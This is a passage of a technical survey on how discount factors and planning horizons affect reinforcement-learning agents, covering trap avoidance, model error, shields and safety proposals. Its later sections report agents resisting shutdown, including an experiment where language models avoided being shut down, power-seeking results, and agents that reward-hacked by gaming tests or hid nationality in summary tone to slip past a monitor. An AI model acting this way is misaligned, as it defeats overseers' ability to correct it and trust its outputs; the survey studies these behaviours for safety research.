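where B is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 things, rounding down. For the 10-state example, B is 462 and the bound is about 1.8 × 10^13. At one step per second, that many steps would take nearly 600,000 years.

The true threshold might be much lower than any upper bound, so Allamigeon and colleagues also looked for environments in which it is high. Their hardest example for an agent maximising reward again involves a small, repeated risk of a trap. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or try an action with a reward of 2W − 1. After each try, if n − 1 unlikely events happen in a row, each with probability 1/M, the agent falls into a state where the reward is −1 per step forever. With the numbers above, each try gives a reward of 19 and has a one in a billion chance of trapping the agent. The risk is worth taking until the horizon reaches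 about 19 billion steps, or 600 years at one step per second. Subtracting 9 from every reward brings them all into the range from −10 to 10 and doesn't change the threshold.

| | Upper bound on 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold | Hardest known examples |
|---|---|---|
| Environments with chance | about 4W × M^(n−1) × B | about (2W − 1) × M^(n−1) |
| Environments without chance, W fixed | order of exp(c√n log n) | order of exp(c(n log n)^(1/3)) |

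In the two entries, c stands for different positive constants. In earlier hard examples with chance, the threshold reached the order of 2^(n/3). The new examples match the upper bound in their dependence on M, but it is not known whether the remaining factor B is necessary. The bound of exp(c√n log n), known before 2026, applies only where every action has only one possible outcome. In such environments the threshold rises more slowly as states are added, but in the known examples it still grows faster than any power of n.

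These are worst cases, and many environments have modest thresholds. Dewanto and Gallagher found a threshold of about 0.83 in a small grid navigation task. A standard learning algorithm settled on worse policies when γ was below that value and learned more slowly when γ was above it.

### When the agent doesn't know its environment

The threshold depends on the exact rewards and probabilities, which a learner is still trying to find out. Dewanto and Gallagher say the threshold is hard to determine even when these are known, and they show that it varies among environments of the same family.

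If the designer can list every environment the agent might be in, they can set γ above the highest threshold on the list. Kosoy assumes this in the main theorem about learning with an adviser. But the list must include the true environment, and a single difficult environment can require an extremely long horizon even if all the others are easy.

Gathering data doesn't make the general bounds more useful, because they grow with M. Allamigeon and colleagues note that M appears naturally when someone estimates probabilities as frequencies. If the agent has tried every action 10 times in each state, M is 10. If it has tried each one 1,000 times, M is 1,000, and the bound for 10 states rises from 1.8 × 10^13 to 1.8 × 10^31 because the model can now contain much smaller risks.

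Small errors in the model are a more serious problem. Suppose the action that pays 1.1 really has a one in a million chance of triggering a trap. A learner that tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly not trigger the trap and may record the risk as zero. The Blackwell-optimal policy for that model takes the action forever, although the Blackwell-optimal policy for the true environment never takes it.

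The harm from this error depends on the horizon. An agent with 1/(1 − γ) = 1,000 would accept a one in a million risk even if it knew about it, and gains about 10% by taking the action. An agent with 1/(1 − γ) = 1 billion takes the same action because its model is wrong, and loses 99.9% of its value by its own measure. With a correct model, its long horizon would have led it to avoid the action.

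Grand-Clément and Petrik acknowledge that values can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and they extend Blackwell optimality to robust planning, where the planner considers a range of possible probabilities and chooses the policy with the best worst case. They prove that a threshold exists here too, for several common kinds of range. In the example, a robust planner with a long enough horizon refuses the action if the range includes any risk above zero. This avoids the trap, but no finite number of trials without an accident can rule out every positive risk, so the agent would never use the action, even if it were harmless, unless told that the risk was exactly zero.

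### Numerical limits

A designer who knew the threshold would still have reasons not to set γ far above it. In single-precision arithmetic, a common number format for machine learning, 1/(1 − γ) can't exceed about 17 million for any γ below 1. The hard 10-state example needs about 19 billion, so this format can't store a high enough γ. More precise formats can, but they run into similar limits in larger environments.

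Rounding causes errors before that limit. If values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1, wasting 1,000 steps lowers a policy's value by about 1,000 × (1 − γ). When γ is one billionth below 1, this is a millionth. A planning program accurate to one part in 100,000 can't detect that difference, so it may return a policy that has the best average reward but wastes the 1,000 steps. For this reason, Dewanto and Gallagher recommend a γ above the Blackwell threshold but below a practical limit that depends on the implementation.

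Denis shows that small errors can do more damage when γ is only just above the threshold. In the distant-reward example with D = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, if γ is 0.996, staying is worth 0.01 and walking about 0.018 on the same scale. A planner with an error of up to 0.01 could choose to stay, which gives up 99% of the long-run average. A higher γ would help here, since walking is worth about 0.90 at γ = 0.9999. So raising γ can make the better policy easier or harder to recognise, depending on whether the difference between the policies is lasting or temporary.

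A high γ also slows learning. Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods for learning without a model that slow down roughly as the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Going from 0.99 to 0.9999 would then make them a million times slower. Planning with a known model is less affected. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that linear programming can find a Blackwell-optimal policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem's description, because the time depends on how many digits it takes to write γ down.

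### Avoiding traps needs less

Defenders of long horizons can reply that avoiding irreversible harm doesn't require a Blackwell-optimal policy. For each state, Kosoy distinguishes the trap-avoiding set, which contains every action that preserves the best attainable long-run value, from the Blackwell-optimal set, which contains the actions that Blackwell-optimal policies take. Every Blackwell-optimal action avoids traps, but many other actions do too.

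If value is scaled so that a permanent reward of 1 is worth 1, wasting a step loses 1 − γ, and spending 1,000 steps in a quasi-trap loses at most 1,000 × (1 − γ). Both losses approach 0 as γ approaches 1, but burning out a motor and working at 80% speed forever loses 0.2 however close γ is to 1. Wasting a step and entering the quasi-trap are therefore in the trap-avoiding set but not the Blackwell-optimal set, and burning out the motor is in neither. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* likewise describes catastrophic actions as those that "lose value to zeroth order in the interest rate", where the interest rate is (1 − γ)/γ.

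This distinction lets Kosoy assume less about the adviser. The adviser must always stay within the trap-avoiding set, but needs only a small positive probability of choosing a Blackwell-optimal action. Someone who never wrecks the machine but often uses it inefficiently would qualify.

It can also shorten the horizon a planner needs. A policy with the best possible average from every state never enters a trap, because it can't include an action that permanently lowers the attainable average. In deterministic environments, Allamigeon and colleagues' results imply that setting 1/(1 − γ) on the order of W × n³ is enough to guarantee the best average, where n is the number of states and W bounds the size of the rewards. For 10 states and rewards between −10 and 10, about 6,600 steps suffice, which is under two hours at one step per second.

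Small errors in estimated rewards also often matter less. If two options give rewards of 1 and 1.000001 per step and the agent can switch between them at any time, a tiny error can make the wrong one appear Blackwell-optimal, but both remain in the trap-avoiding set.

The reply is much weaker when chance is involved. In Allamigeon and colleagues' hard example, the tempting action is a trap by Kosoy's test because each use slightly lowers the expected long-run value. A planner needs a horizon of about 19 billion steps to reject it. Likewise, a learner that has recorded a one-in-a-million risk as zero will misjudge which actions avoid traps, as well as which are Blackwell-optimal.

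Avoiding traps also isn't enough for an agent to do well. Kosoy points out that every arm of a slot machine is in the trap-avoiding set, so an agent can pull arms at random forever without entering a trap, but its average loss per step never shrinks.

The sets of trap-avoiding and Blackwell-optimal policies both depend on expected values. The irreversible leap from the previous section is a trap if its chance of success is 60%, because staying safe then has the higher expected value. If the chance is 70% and the agent cannot inspect first, taking the leap is both trap-avoiding and Blackwell-optimal, despite the 30% chance of permanent ruin.

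## The view that planning should stop where the model stops being reliable

A learning agent plans with a model it has estimated from data, and that model usually predicts the near future better than the distant future. In the previous section, a model that missed a one-in-a-million risk ruined an agent with a horizon of a billion steps but did not harm one with a horizon of 1,000. Some researchers therefore shorten the planning horizon to match the model's quality, while keeping the evaluation horizon as long as the designer wants.

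### Why distant plans go wrong

An agent looks several steps ahead by predicting the next state, then feeding that prediction back into the model to predict the one after it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) describes how errors compound. A small mistake can produce a state unlike any in the data, where the model's next prediction is even worse. Errors add up even without that effect. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 10-step prediction has about a 90% chance of being entirely correct, and a 100-step prediction only about 37%.

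Planning also tends to favor policies whose value the model overstates, because the planner searches for the policy with the highest value according to the model. If 1,000 policies are equally good and the model's estimates of their values are noisy, the planner picks the one whose value the model overestimates most. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a statistical model fitting the noise in its data.

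### The bound on planning loss

Jiang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Their agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and R_max, but not the transition probabilities. It tries each action in each state n times and uses the observed frequencies of the next states as its model. It then computes the policy that would be optimal for discount factor γ if the model were correct. The planning loss is how much less this policy earns than the best policy when both run in the true environment and the designer judges them with the evaluation discount factor γ_eval, taking the largest difference over all starting states.

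With S states and A actions, the planning loss is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2SA|Π| / δ) / (2n)].

Here |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, given the rewards, under some set of transition probabilities. The formula is easier to read with H = 1/(1 − γ) for the planning horizon and H_eval = 1/(1 − γ_eval) for the evaluation horizon:

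R_max × (H_eval − H) + 2R_max × H² × √[ln(2SA|Π| / δ) / (2n)].

The term before the plus sign is the loss from short sight, the most reward the agent could miss by planning with H instead of H_eval. It is zero when the two are equal. It doesn't depend on n, because more data doesn't make up for ignoring the distant future.

The rest is the loss from estimation error. One factor of H appears because a wrong transition probability can send the agent, in its plan, to a state whose value is off by up to H × R_max. The other appears because the same error affects every step of the plan, and about H steps count. This loss shrinks as the square root of n grows.

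A longer horizon also increases |Π|. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is optimal whatever the transition probabilities (if no state has a tie for the highest reward). Jiang and colleagues prove that |Π| never falls as γ rises and eventually reaches at least A^(S−2). For 10 states and 2 actions, that is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more candidate policies, the planner is more likely to find one that only looks good in the data. Arumugam and colleagues estimated |Π| in random environments of this size by generating transition probabilities until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count rose gradually with γ, so a small change in γ only slightly changes how freely the planner can fit noise.

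Because only the estimation error shrinks with data, the best γ rises as n grows. If |Π| stays fixed, the horizon that minimizes the bound is proportional to the square root of n, so quadrupling the data doubles it. The table gives the values for 10 states, 2 actions, rewards up to 1, an evaluation horizon of 100 and δ = 0.05, with |Π| set to its maximum of 1,024.

| Samples of each action in each state | Horizon with the lowest bound | Bound at that horizon | Bound at H = 100 |
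|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 98.5 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 95.2 | 522 |
| 100,000 | 30.3 | 84.9 | 165 |
| 1,000,000 | 95.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 |

No policy can earn more than 100 in this environment, so a bound of 95.2 guarantees very little, and one of 522 guarantees nothing. The theorem explains why the best horizon should grow with data, but its bound is far too loose for choosing a horizon. Arumugam and colleagues, using a smaller estimate of |Π|, likewise found that the bound favours the full evaluation horizon only above about 900,000 samples.

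### Experiments with limited data

In experiments, shorter horizons help even when there is far less data than the bound requires. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. For each environment they created 1,000 data sets of each size, from 5 to 50 runs of ten steps. Even the largest data sets contained about 25 samples of each action in each state. They planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss in the true environment.

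The loss was usually lowest at an intermediate γ. The best value averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a horizon of two or three steps in a problem with an evaluation horizon of 100. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every environment. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner that had an accurate simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. In a puzzle where a rover collects rocks, the planner did best at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased as the number of simulated runs went from 5,000 to 100,000. Limited computing time can therefore favor a shorter planning horizon, just as limited data can.

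An agent can also get more data from similar tasks. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) gave an agent 15 related tasks in turn, with only five samples of each action in each state per task. For each new task, the agent combined these samples with the average of what it had observed in earlier tasks. Over 100 runs with γ_eval at 0.99, the best planning γ rose from below 0.5 in the early tasks to above 0.7 in the later ones. When the tasks had little in common, the best γ stayed at about 0.5. In another test, schedules that raised γ as the agent gained experience did better than planning with γ at 0.99 from the start.

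A study of batteries tests the effect of prediction errors more directly, because its planner learns nothing and simply receives forecasts. de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design*, simulated batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Every three hours, the planner receives a new price forecast, whose errors grow with distance, and makes a new plan. They tried six batteries, nine artificial price series and five levels of forecast error, and looked for the look-ahead that earned the most over two weeks. These are the results for prices resembling those on the Estonian day-ahead market, where an error level of 1 is roughly that of real forecasts:

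| Time to charge or discharge | Error 0.1 | Error 1 | Error 3 | Error 6 | Error 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 4 hours | 26 hours | 19 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 hours | 28 hours | 15 hours | 9 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours |

Slow batteries benefit from a long look-ahead when forecasts are good, but lose most of that benefit when forecasts are bad. The pattern has exceptions. With prices resembling those on a balancing market, the best look-ahead for the 4-hour battery went from 20 hours to 11, then 13, then 6. Some of these differences mean little, because revenue is often almost the same over a wide range of look-aheads.

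Looking too far ahead usually cost little when forecast errors were at the day-ahead level, but in one case with less variable prices, a 4-hour battery lost 30% of its revenue. De-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues give examples of losses of 4.2% and 6.3% at three times that error level. These mistakes aren't permanent, since a battery that sells too early can charge again.

### A blunt instrument

Statisticians use the term regularisation for methods that stop a model from fitting noise, often by limiting how complex it can be. Lowering γ does this for plans. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, show that planning with a lower discount factor γ' is like keeping the original γ and adding, to the chance of dying that γ already implies, a further chance per step of

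ε = (γ − γ') / γ

Going from 0.99 to 0.9 adds a chance of 9.1% per step.

They also prove that the best policy is the same if the agent jumps to a random state with probability ε instead of dying. In a 10-state environment, an agent that plans at 0.9 instead of 0.99 therefore chooses as if it would escape from any single-state trap after about 12 steps on average. Even if its model represents the trap correctly, the shorter horizon makes the agent plan as if the trap were temporary.

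The same ε applies everywhere, whether the agent has tried an action twice or a thousand times. Rathnam and colleagues show that this is statistically like adding more imaginary data where the agent already has more real data, the opposite of what a designer would want.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a more selective method, in which the agent learns how quickly its model's errors accumulate around each state and sets the planning horizon for that state accordingly. In the paper's experiments, this made learning considerably more efficient.

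Another option is to leave γ unchanged and plan as if the agent will sometimes act at random. Arumugam and colleagues found that this reduces overfitting about as well as a lower γ. Rathnam and colleagues expected it to work better where mistakes are catastrophic, because a planner that accounts for random slips avoids places where a slip would be disastrous. They tested this in a small grid world with a cliff, where the penalty is 100 for a fall and 1 for any other move. The prediction held when the data came from random actions, but the ranking of the methods reversed when some of the data came from the best policy. In another test world, with a small reward nearby and a large one far away, none of the methods helped once most of the data came from the best policy. Whether a shorter horizon is useful therefore depends on how the data was collected as well as how much there is.

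### The danger of collecting data

These analyses take the data as given. The theorem of Jiang and colleagues requires n samples of every action in every state. If an action is fatal, the agent has to take it n times and be restored after each. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues and by Arumugam and colleagues, the data came from random actions in randomly chosen starting states. Khetarpal and colleagues assume a simulator that supplies samples on request. The planning loss does not include what the agent loses while gathering the data. In Heaven or Hell, the agent loses all future reward the first time it tries the wrong action.

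The random environments are also a poor test of trap avoidance, because they contain almost no traps. Each action can lead to five of the ten states, so an agent can nearly always return to where it was, and planning only a few steps ahead does little harm. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari study how the loss from a short horizon depends on the structure of the rewards and transitions when the planner's model is accurate. The horizons of two or three steps that did best in the random environments could be disastrous in environments with a different structure.

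For example, suppose an agent with a perfect model can choose a safe action that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or a tempting one that gives 1.1 per step for 50 steps and then nothing. At γ = 0.9, the agent takes the tempting action because it is worth 10.9 and the safe one 10. At γ_eval = 0.99, the tempting action is worth only 43 and the safe one 100. The agent chooses the safe action only if it plans with γ above about 0.953. The loss of 57 is within the bound, which allows a loss of up to 99 (1.1 × 90) from planning with γ = 0.9, but a designer who tunes γ in environments without traps will not notice it.

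A shorter horizon can even make an agent disregard a trap that it knows well. Suppose the earlier action, which gives a reward of 1.1, triggers a permanent trap with probability p = 1 in 100 at each use. An agent with 10,000 samples of this action has seen the trap about 100 times, so its estimate of p is good. But the recommended horizon for that much data, based on the bound in the table, is about 10, and an agent with H = 10 accepts any p below 1 in 90. It therefore takes the action and loses 45% of its value, as measured with the designer's horizon of 100. Shortening the horizon guards against model errors by ignoring distant consequences, including those that the model predicts correctly.

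### A separate look-ahead for danger

One reply from research on safe reinforcement learning is that an agent can avoid disasters without predicting distant rewards accurately. It only needs to detect danger early enough, and many dangers become apparent quickly. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a car that approaches a pedestrian too fast and gets too close will hit them even if it brakes at once, but to avoid this the driver never has to look further ahead than the time it takes to stop.

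In Thomas and colleagues' method, an engineer marks the states that count as failures, such as a collision or a fall. Some other states are doomed, meaning the agent has not failed yet but will, whatever it does. The engineer doesn't have to identify these. Thomas and colleagues assume only that every doomed state leads to failure within h steps and that the environment involves no chance. They then change the rewards so that an agent that fails receives −C at every step from then on.

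To find how large C has to be, compare the best case for an agent that enters a doomed state with the worst case for one that stays safe. The doomed agent can receive at most the highest reward, r_max, for h steps and then −C forever. With the factor 1 − γ in front, so that the weights add up to 1, this is worth

r_max × (1 − γ^h) − C × γ^h.

The safe agent can always remain safe, so it receives at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step, which is worth r_min. Safety is better even in this comparison if

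r_max × (1 − γ^h) − C × γ^h < r_min,

and solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^h − r_max.

If the penalty is above this value, every optimal policy always takes a safe action where one is available. The table gives this threshold for rewards between 0 and 1.

| Steps until failure, h | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 193 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
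| 100 | about 37,600 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| 500 | about 7.6 × 10^22 | 151 | 0.65 |

The penalty has to offset discounting, so it grows exponentially with h. As long as h is not much longer than the planning horizon, a moderate penalty is enough, and the designer can choose γ for other reasons. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of about 19 per step after ruin is enough to make the agent prefer the safe action, which yields 1 per step, to 1.1 per step for 50 steps followed by ruin.

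This calculation assumes a perfect model. For a learned model, Thomas and colleagues have the model predict a set of possible next states, and the agent plans for the worst of them. If the true next state is always in the set, and some action still looks at least as good as receiving r_min forever, the agent's chosen action is safe. In unfamiliar states the set may have to be so large that no action meets the second condition, and the guarantee doesn't hold.

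They tested the method on four simulated robots that have to move forward without falling over (or, for one, without its head touching the ground). The agent used γ = 0.99 but simulated only 10 steps ahead with its learned model, and used learned value estimates for anything later. Compared with several safety methods that don't use a model, it earned similar or higher rewards with far fewer failures. It also failed less often than the same algorithm without the penalty. Larger penalties reduced failures further but slowed learning.

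The robots still fell during training, and each fall ended the episode, so the agent could start again. The tested version also averaged over several learned models instead of planning for the worst prediction, because worst-case planning made the agent too cautious to explore. The experiments therefore support using a short look-ahead to reduce accidents, but they don't show that an agent can learn without having any.

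The method works when an unsafe action makes failure certain, but small repeated risks of a trap remain a problem. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version in which an action counts as unsafe if even the best later choices leave a probability of at least p of failure. They assume that, after such an action, failure comes within h steps with probability at least q. A penalty can satisfy the resulting condition only if q × γ^h is greater than p, but they note that q can't be greater than p, so the condition never holds. No penalty on failure is therefore sure to separate an action with a failure risk of exactly p, which counts as unsafe, from one with a risk just under p, which counts as safe.

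### Shields

A shield blocks dangerous actions instead of just penalizing them. Before the agent acts, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by a simple backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. If the backup policy can bring the agent to a safe stop within a set number of steps, the shield allows the action; otherwise, it replaces it with another.

The older form of this method, model predictive shielding, replaces the agent's action with the backup's, so a robot that meets an obstacle tends to stop and stay there. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) let a planner choose the replacement. The planner searches a few steps ahead for the sequence with the highest reward, considers only states from which the backup still works, and uses the agent's learned estimates to value what comes after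 the last step.

The experiments covered 13 simulated tasks, each run five times with a look-ahead of five steps. In the eight tasks with moving obstacles, the new shield intervened 76% less often than the old one. The difference was largest in a task where the agent has to slip through openings in two thick rotating walls. There the new shield intervened 24 times per episode, compared with 240 for the old one, and the agent's average return was 13.0 instead of −0.9. Three standard methods that only penalise or limit failures had negative average returns in every task with moving obstacles, because their agents learned to avoid the goal along with the obstacles.

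In the same task, Banerjee and colleagues compared look-aheads of 1, 5 and 9 steps. With one step, the agent earned much less reward and triggered the shield far more often. With nine steps it learned faster than with five, but both ended at the same level. This fits their theorem that the reward lost through replacement actions shrinks roughly in proportion to γ^n, where n is the look-ahead. The computation needed for the search grows exponentially with depth, so they had good reason to stop at five.

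The look-ahead in this comparison affects only how well the agent performs. The agent's safety comes from a separate check that the backup policy works, which is the same at every depth. An agent can therefore plan rewards over five steps and remain safe indefinitely, provided that the simulation is exact and a standstill is safe. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires a perfect model of a deterministic environment, and an agent that is still learning how its environment works doesn't have such a model.

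### When harm takes longer to show

Both methods can fail if harm appears later than the designer expected. Suppose a designer believes that every doomed state fails within 10 steps, and sets γ to 0.9 and C to 2, just above the threshold. The agent can choose a safe action with a reward of 0.9 per step or a fatal action with a reward of 1 per step until it fails. If failure comes within 32 steps, the agent still chooses the safe action because its reward is high. If failure takes 33 steps or more, the agent chooses the fatal action. At a delay of 50 steps, it values the fatal action at 0.985 and the safe one at 0.9.

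The designer can assume a larger h, but with a short planning horizon the penalty soon becomes unmanageable. At γ = 0.9 and h = 100, the agent would rather earn nothing forever than take a 1 in 37,600 chance of immediate failure in return for the highest possible reward. A learned model will often predict risks of that size by mistake, and the agent would then do nothing. Raising γ allows a smaller penalty, but it also lengthens the planning horizon, which brings back the estimation errors.

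The model also has to predict the failure. Thomas and colleagues advise simulating at least h steps ahead, but note that errors can compound more in longer simulations. With a 1% chance of error per step, a 300-step prediction has only a 5% chance of being right at every step. Learned value estimates can cover what happens after the simulation ends, but the agent learns them from experience, and a month of data won't include a harm that takes a year to appear.

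A shield has the same weakness if stopping is safe only for a while. A car that brakes and stops on a railway crossing avoids every collision in the next few seconds, and a check that covers only those seconds would approve the stop. The shield can reject it only if someone has programmed it to account for trains.

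## The view that short horizons keep AI systems from making dangerous long-range plans

Shields and penalties protect against harms the designers have thought of. But an agent may pursue a goal that its designers would reject if they understood it, and a long horizon then gives it reasons to stop them from correcting the mistake. Money, influence and continued operation help with almost any ten-year plan but with few ten-second plans. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to keep horizons short even when the agent's model is accurate.

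### Shutdown as a trap

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it runs and nothing after someone shuts it down. Shutdown is then a trap by the agent's own measure. A patient agent avoids traps, so the same calculation that produces the caution people want also leads it to resist shutdown.

An agent with planning horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) that expects to be shut down at the next step would give up as much as H − 1 units of reward to prevent it. That is 9 units at H = 10 and 999 at H = 1,000.

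The horizon matters even more when the shutdown is some way off. Suppose the operators plan to switch the agent off in 100 steps, and it can prevent this by working on the problem for the next 50 steps without reward. It gives up the first 50 rewards and gains all those from step 100 onwards, which is worthwhile if

γ¹⁰⁰ > 1 − γ⁵⁰.

The agent does better by resisting shutdown when its discount factor γ is above about 0.9904, or its horizon H is above about 104. At γ = 0.999, resisting gives up 4.9% of the agent's total discount weight to gain 90.5%, so it resists. At γ = 0.9, resisting would gain less than 0.003%, so the agent keeps working until the operators switch it off.

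Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a more general result that doesn't assume a discount factor. It assumes that the agent can rank any two courses of events, ranks them consistently, and will sometimes accept a lower reward at one step for a sufficiently higher one later. If such an agent would rather keep running than have somebody press its shutdown button, it will give up some reward early on to avoid shutdown, because higher reward later can make up for the loss. If it prefers shutdown, the same reasoning shows that it will give up reward to bring shutdown about. In both cases, a more patient agent will give up more.

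Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. To be of much use, it should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. But if it expects to find nothing after a shutdown, it will also give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second. With a constant discount factor, this requires only γ > 50/101 (about 0.495), which is a horizon of two steps.

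A short horizon therefore limits how much an agent will give up to stay on, but the agent will still give up something unless γ is zero. Thornley considers impatient agents a promising idea, but notes that every degree of impatience makes an agent either less useful or harder to shut down safely. The approach works only if people can ensure that the agent would lose more by tampering with the button than it is willing to give up.

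### Which goals favour power

Not every goal gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues ask how often an agent would have such a reason across many different ways of assigning rewards to outcomes.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hallway that leads to nine rooms, and it can stay in any room forever. The shutdown state, the hallway and each room get a random reward from the same range. If the horizon is short (γ close to 0), the agent compares only shutdown with the hallway, and shutdown is better half the time. If the horizon is long enough (γ close enough to 1), the single step in the hallway hardly matters, and shutdown is best only when its reward beats those of all nine rooms, which happens one time in ten.

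Turner and colleagues prove this tendency for agents that maximise average reward, the limiting case of γ = 1. They also show that actions which increase an agent's power at γ = 1 still do so at every γ close enough to 1. Power here means roughly how well the agent could do on average across many possible goals. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends the results to many ways of making decisions other than perfect optimisation.

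Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply a similar argument to learned goals. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. If one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another new state that the agent can keep returning to produces a second function. This function fits the training data equally well, but under it shutdown is no longer the best choice once γ is above a certain threshold. The more such states there are, the larger the share of possible reward functions that favour staying on.

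Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that training affects how an agent behaves in new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it is unfamiliar. In a related objection to Turner's argument, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the effects of most rearrangements of an agent's values are weak evidence of how that agent will behave.

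Thorstad also points out that a request to shut down is evidence. An agent that cares about people may conclude from an urgent request that carrying on would end in disaster, and so prefer to stop. A longer horizon strengthens this agent's reason to comply, because it gives more weight to the disaster. The argument for short horizons is therefore strongest where designers can't be sure that the agent has the right goals.

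Resistance to shutdown doesn't require a long horizon either. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The experiment gives little evidence of long-range goals, since the unfinished problems were reason enough to keep going.

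### Agents with no future

*Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) considers the extreme case of myopic agents with γ = 0. One example is an agent that imitates a human as well as it can at each moment. It would never give somebody an overly simple plan just to make that person's next actions easier to imitate.

The proposed test for myopia is a button that gives the agent a reward of 1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent presses it. Researchers want the agent to press it reliably, because refraining means giving up reward now for more later. An agent that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims after release makes the same kind of trade. But a cautious agent would also refrain from pressing the button.

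Even with γ = 0, an agent might refrain for reasons other than patience. It might assume that its predecessor reasons as it does, so that if it presses, its predecessor must have pressed too. It then expects a total of −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. In another version, every agent after step 1,000 receives the −10. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000. One suggested remedy is to build agents that cannot reason in these ways, but nobody knows how to do this reliably.

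*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, proposes physically isolating an agent called BoMAI, which works with a human operator in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it gets during the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent expects that any power it gained in the outside world would come too late to increase its reward. It can still plan across a whole episode, so it is not completely myopic and can be useful.

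Under their assumptions, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that BoMAI eventually performs at least as well as a human and pursues no goals outside the room. They argue only informally about the period before that, when the agent still has to learn that its reward stops when the door opens. A human mentor could teach it this in early episodes. The three researchers also acknowledge that the design is impractical without a workable approximation of general intelligence.

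### Foresight from an overseer

An agent that optimises only its next step is no use for long tasks unless the foresight comes from somewhere else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, have an overseer supply it. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training favours the action with the highest value of

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards that the agent actually collects later in place of this estimate.

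This separates caution from resistance to shutdown. An overseer can disapprove of an action that would wreck the machine without approving of one that would disable the off switch. With a single long horizon, the designer can't get caution without resistance to shutdown unless the reward distinguishes between the two.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, because they don't affect the quantity it maximises. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for example by misleading a human rater.

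"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" tests its method in three environments. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model scores whether the tests are correct, but not whether they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to cheat. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, it submitted the same sorted list for all ten tests, followed by code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It received less reward during training but did better on hidden tests that it could not influence.

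In the second environment, the agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent did much worse, while the MONA agent's results stayed about the same.

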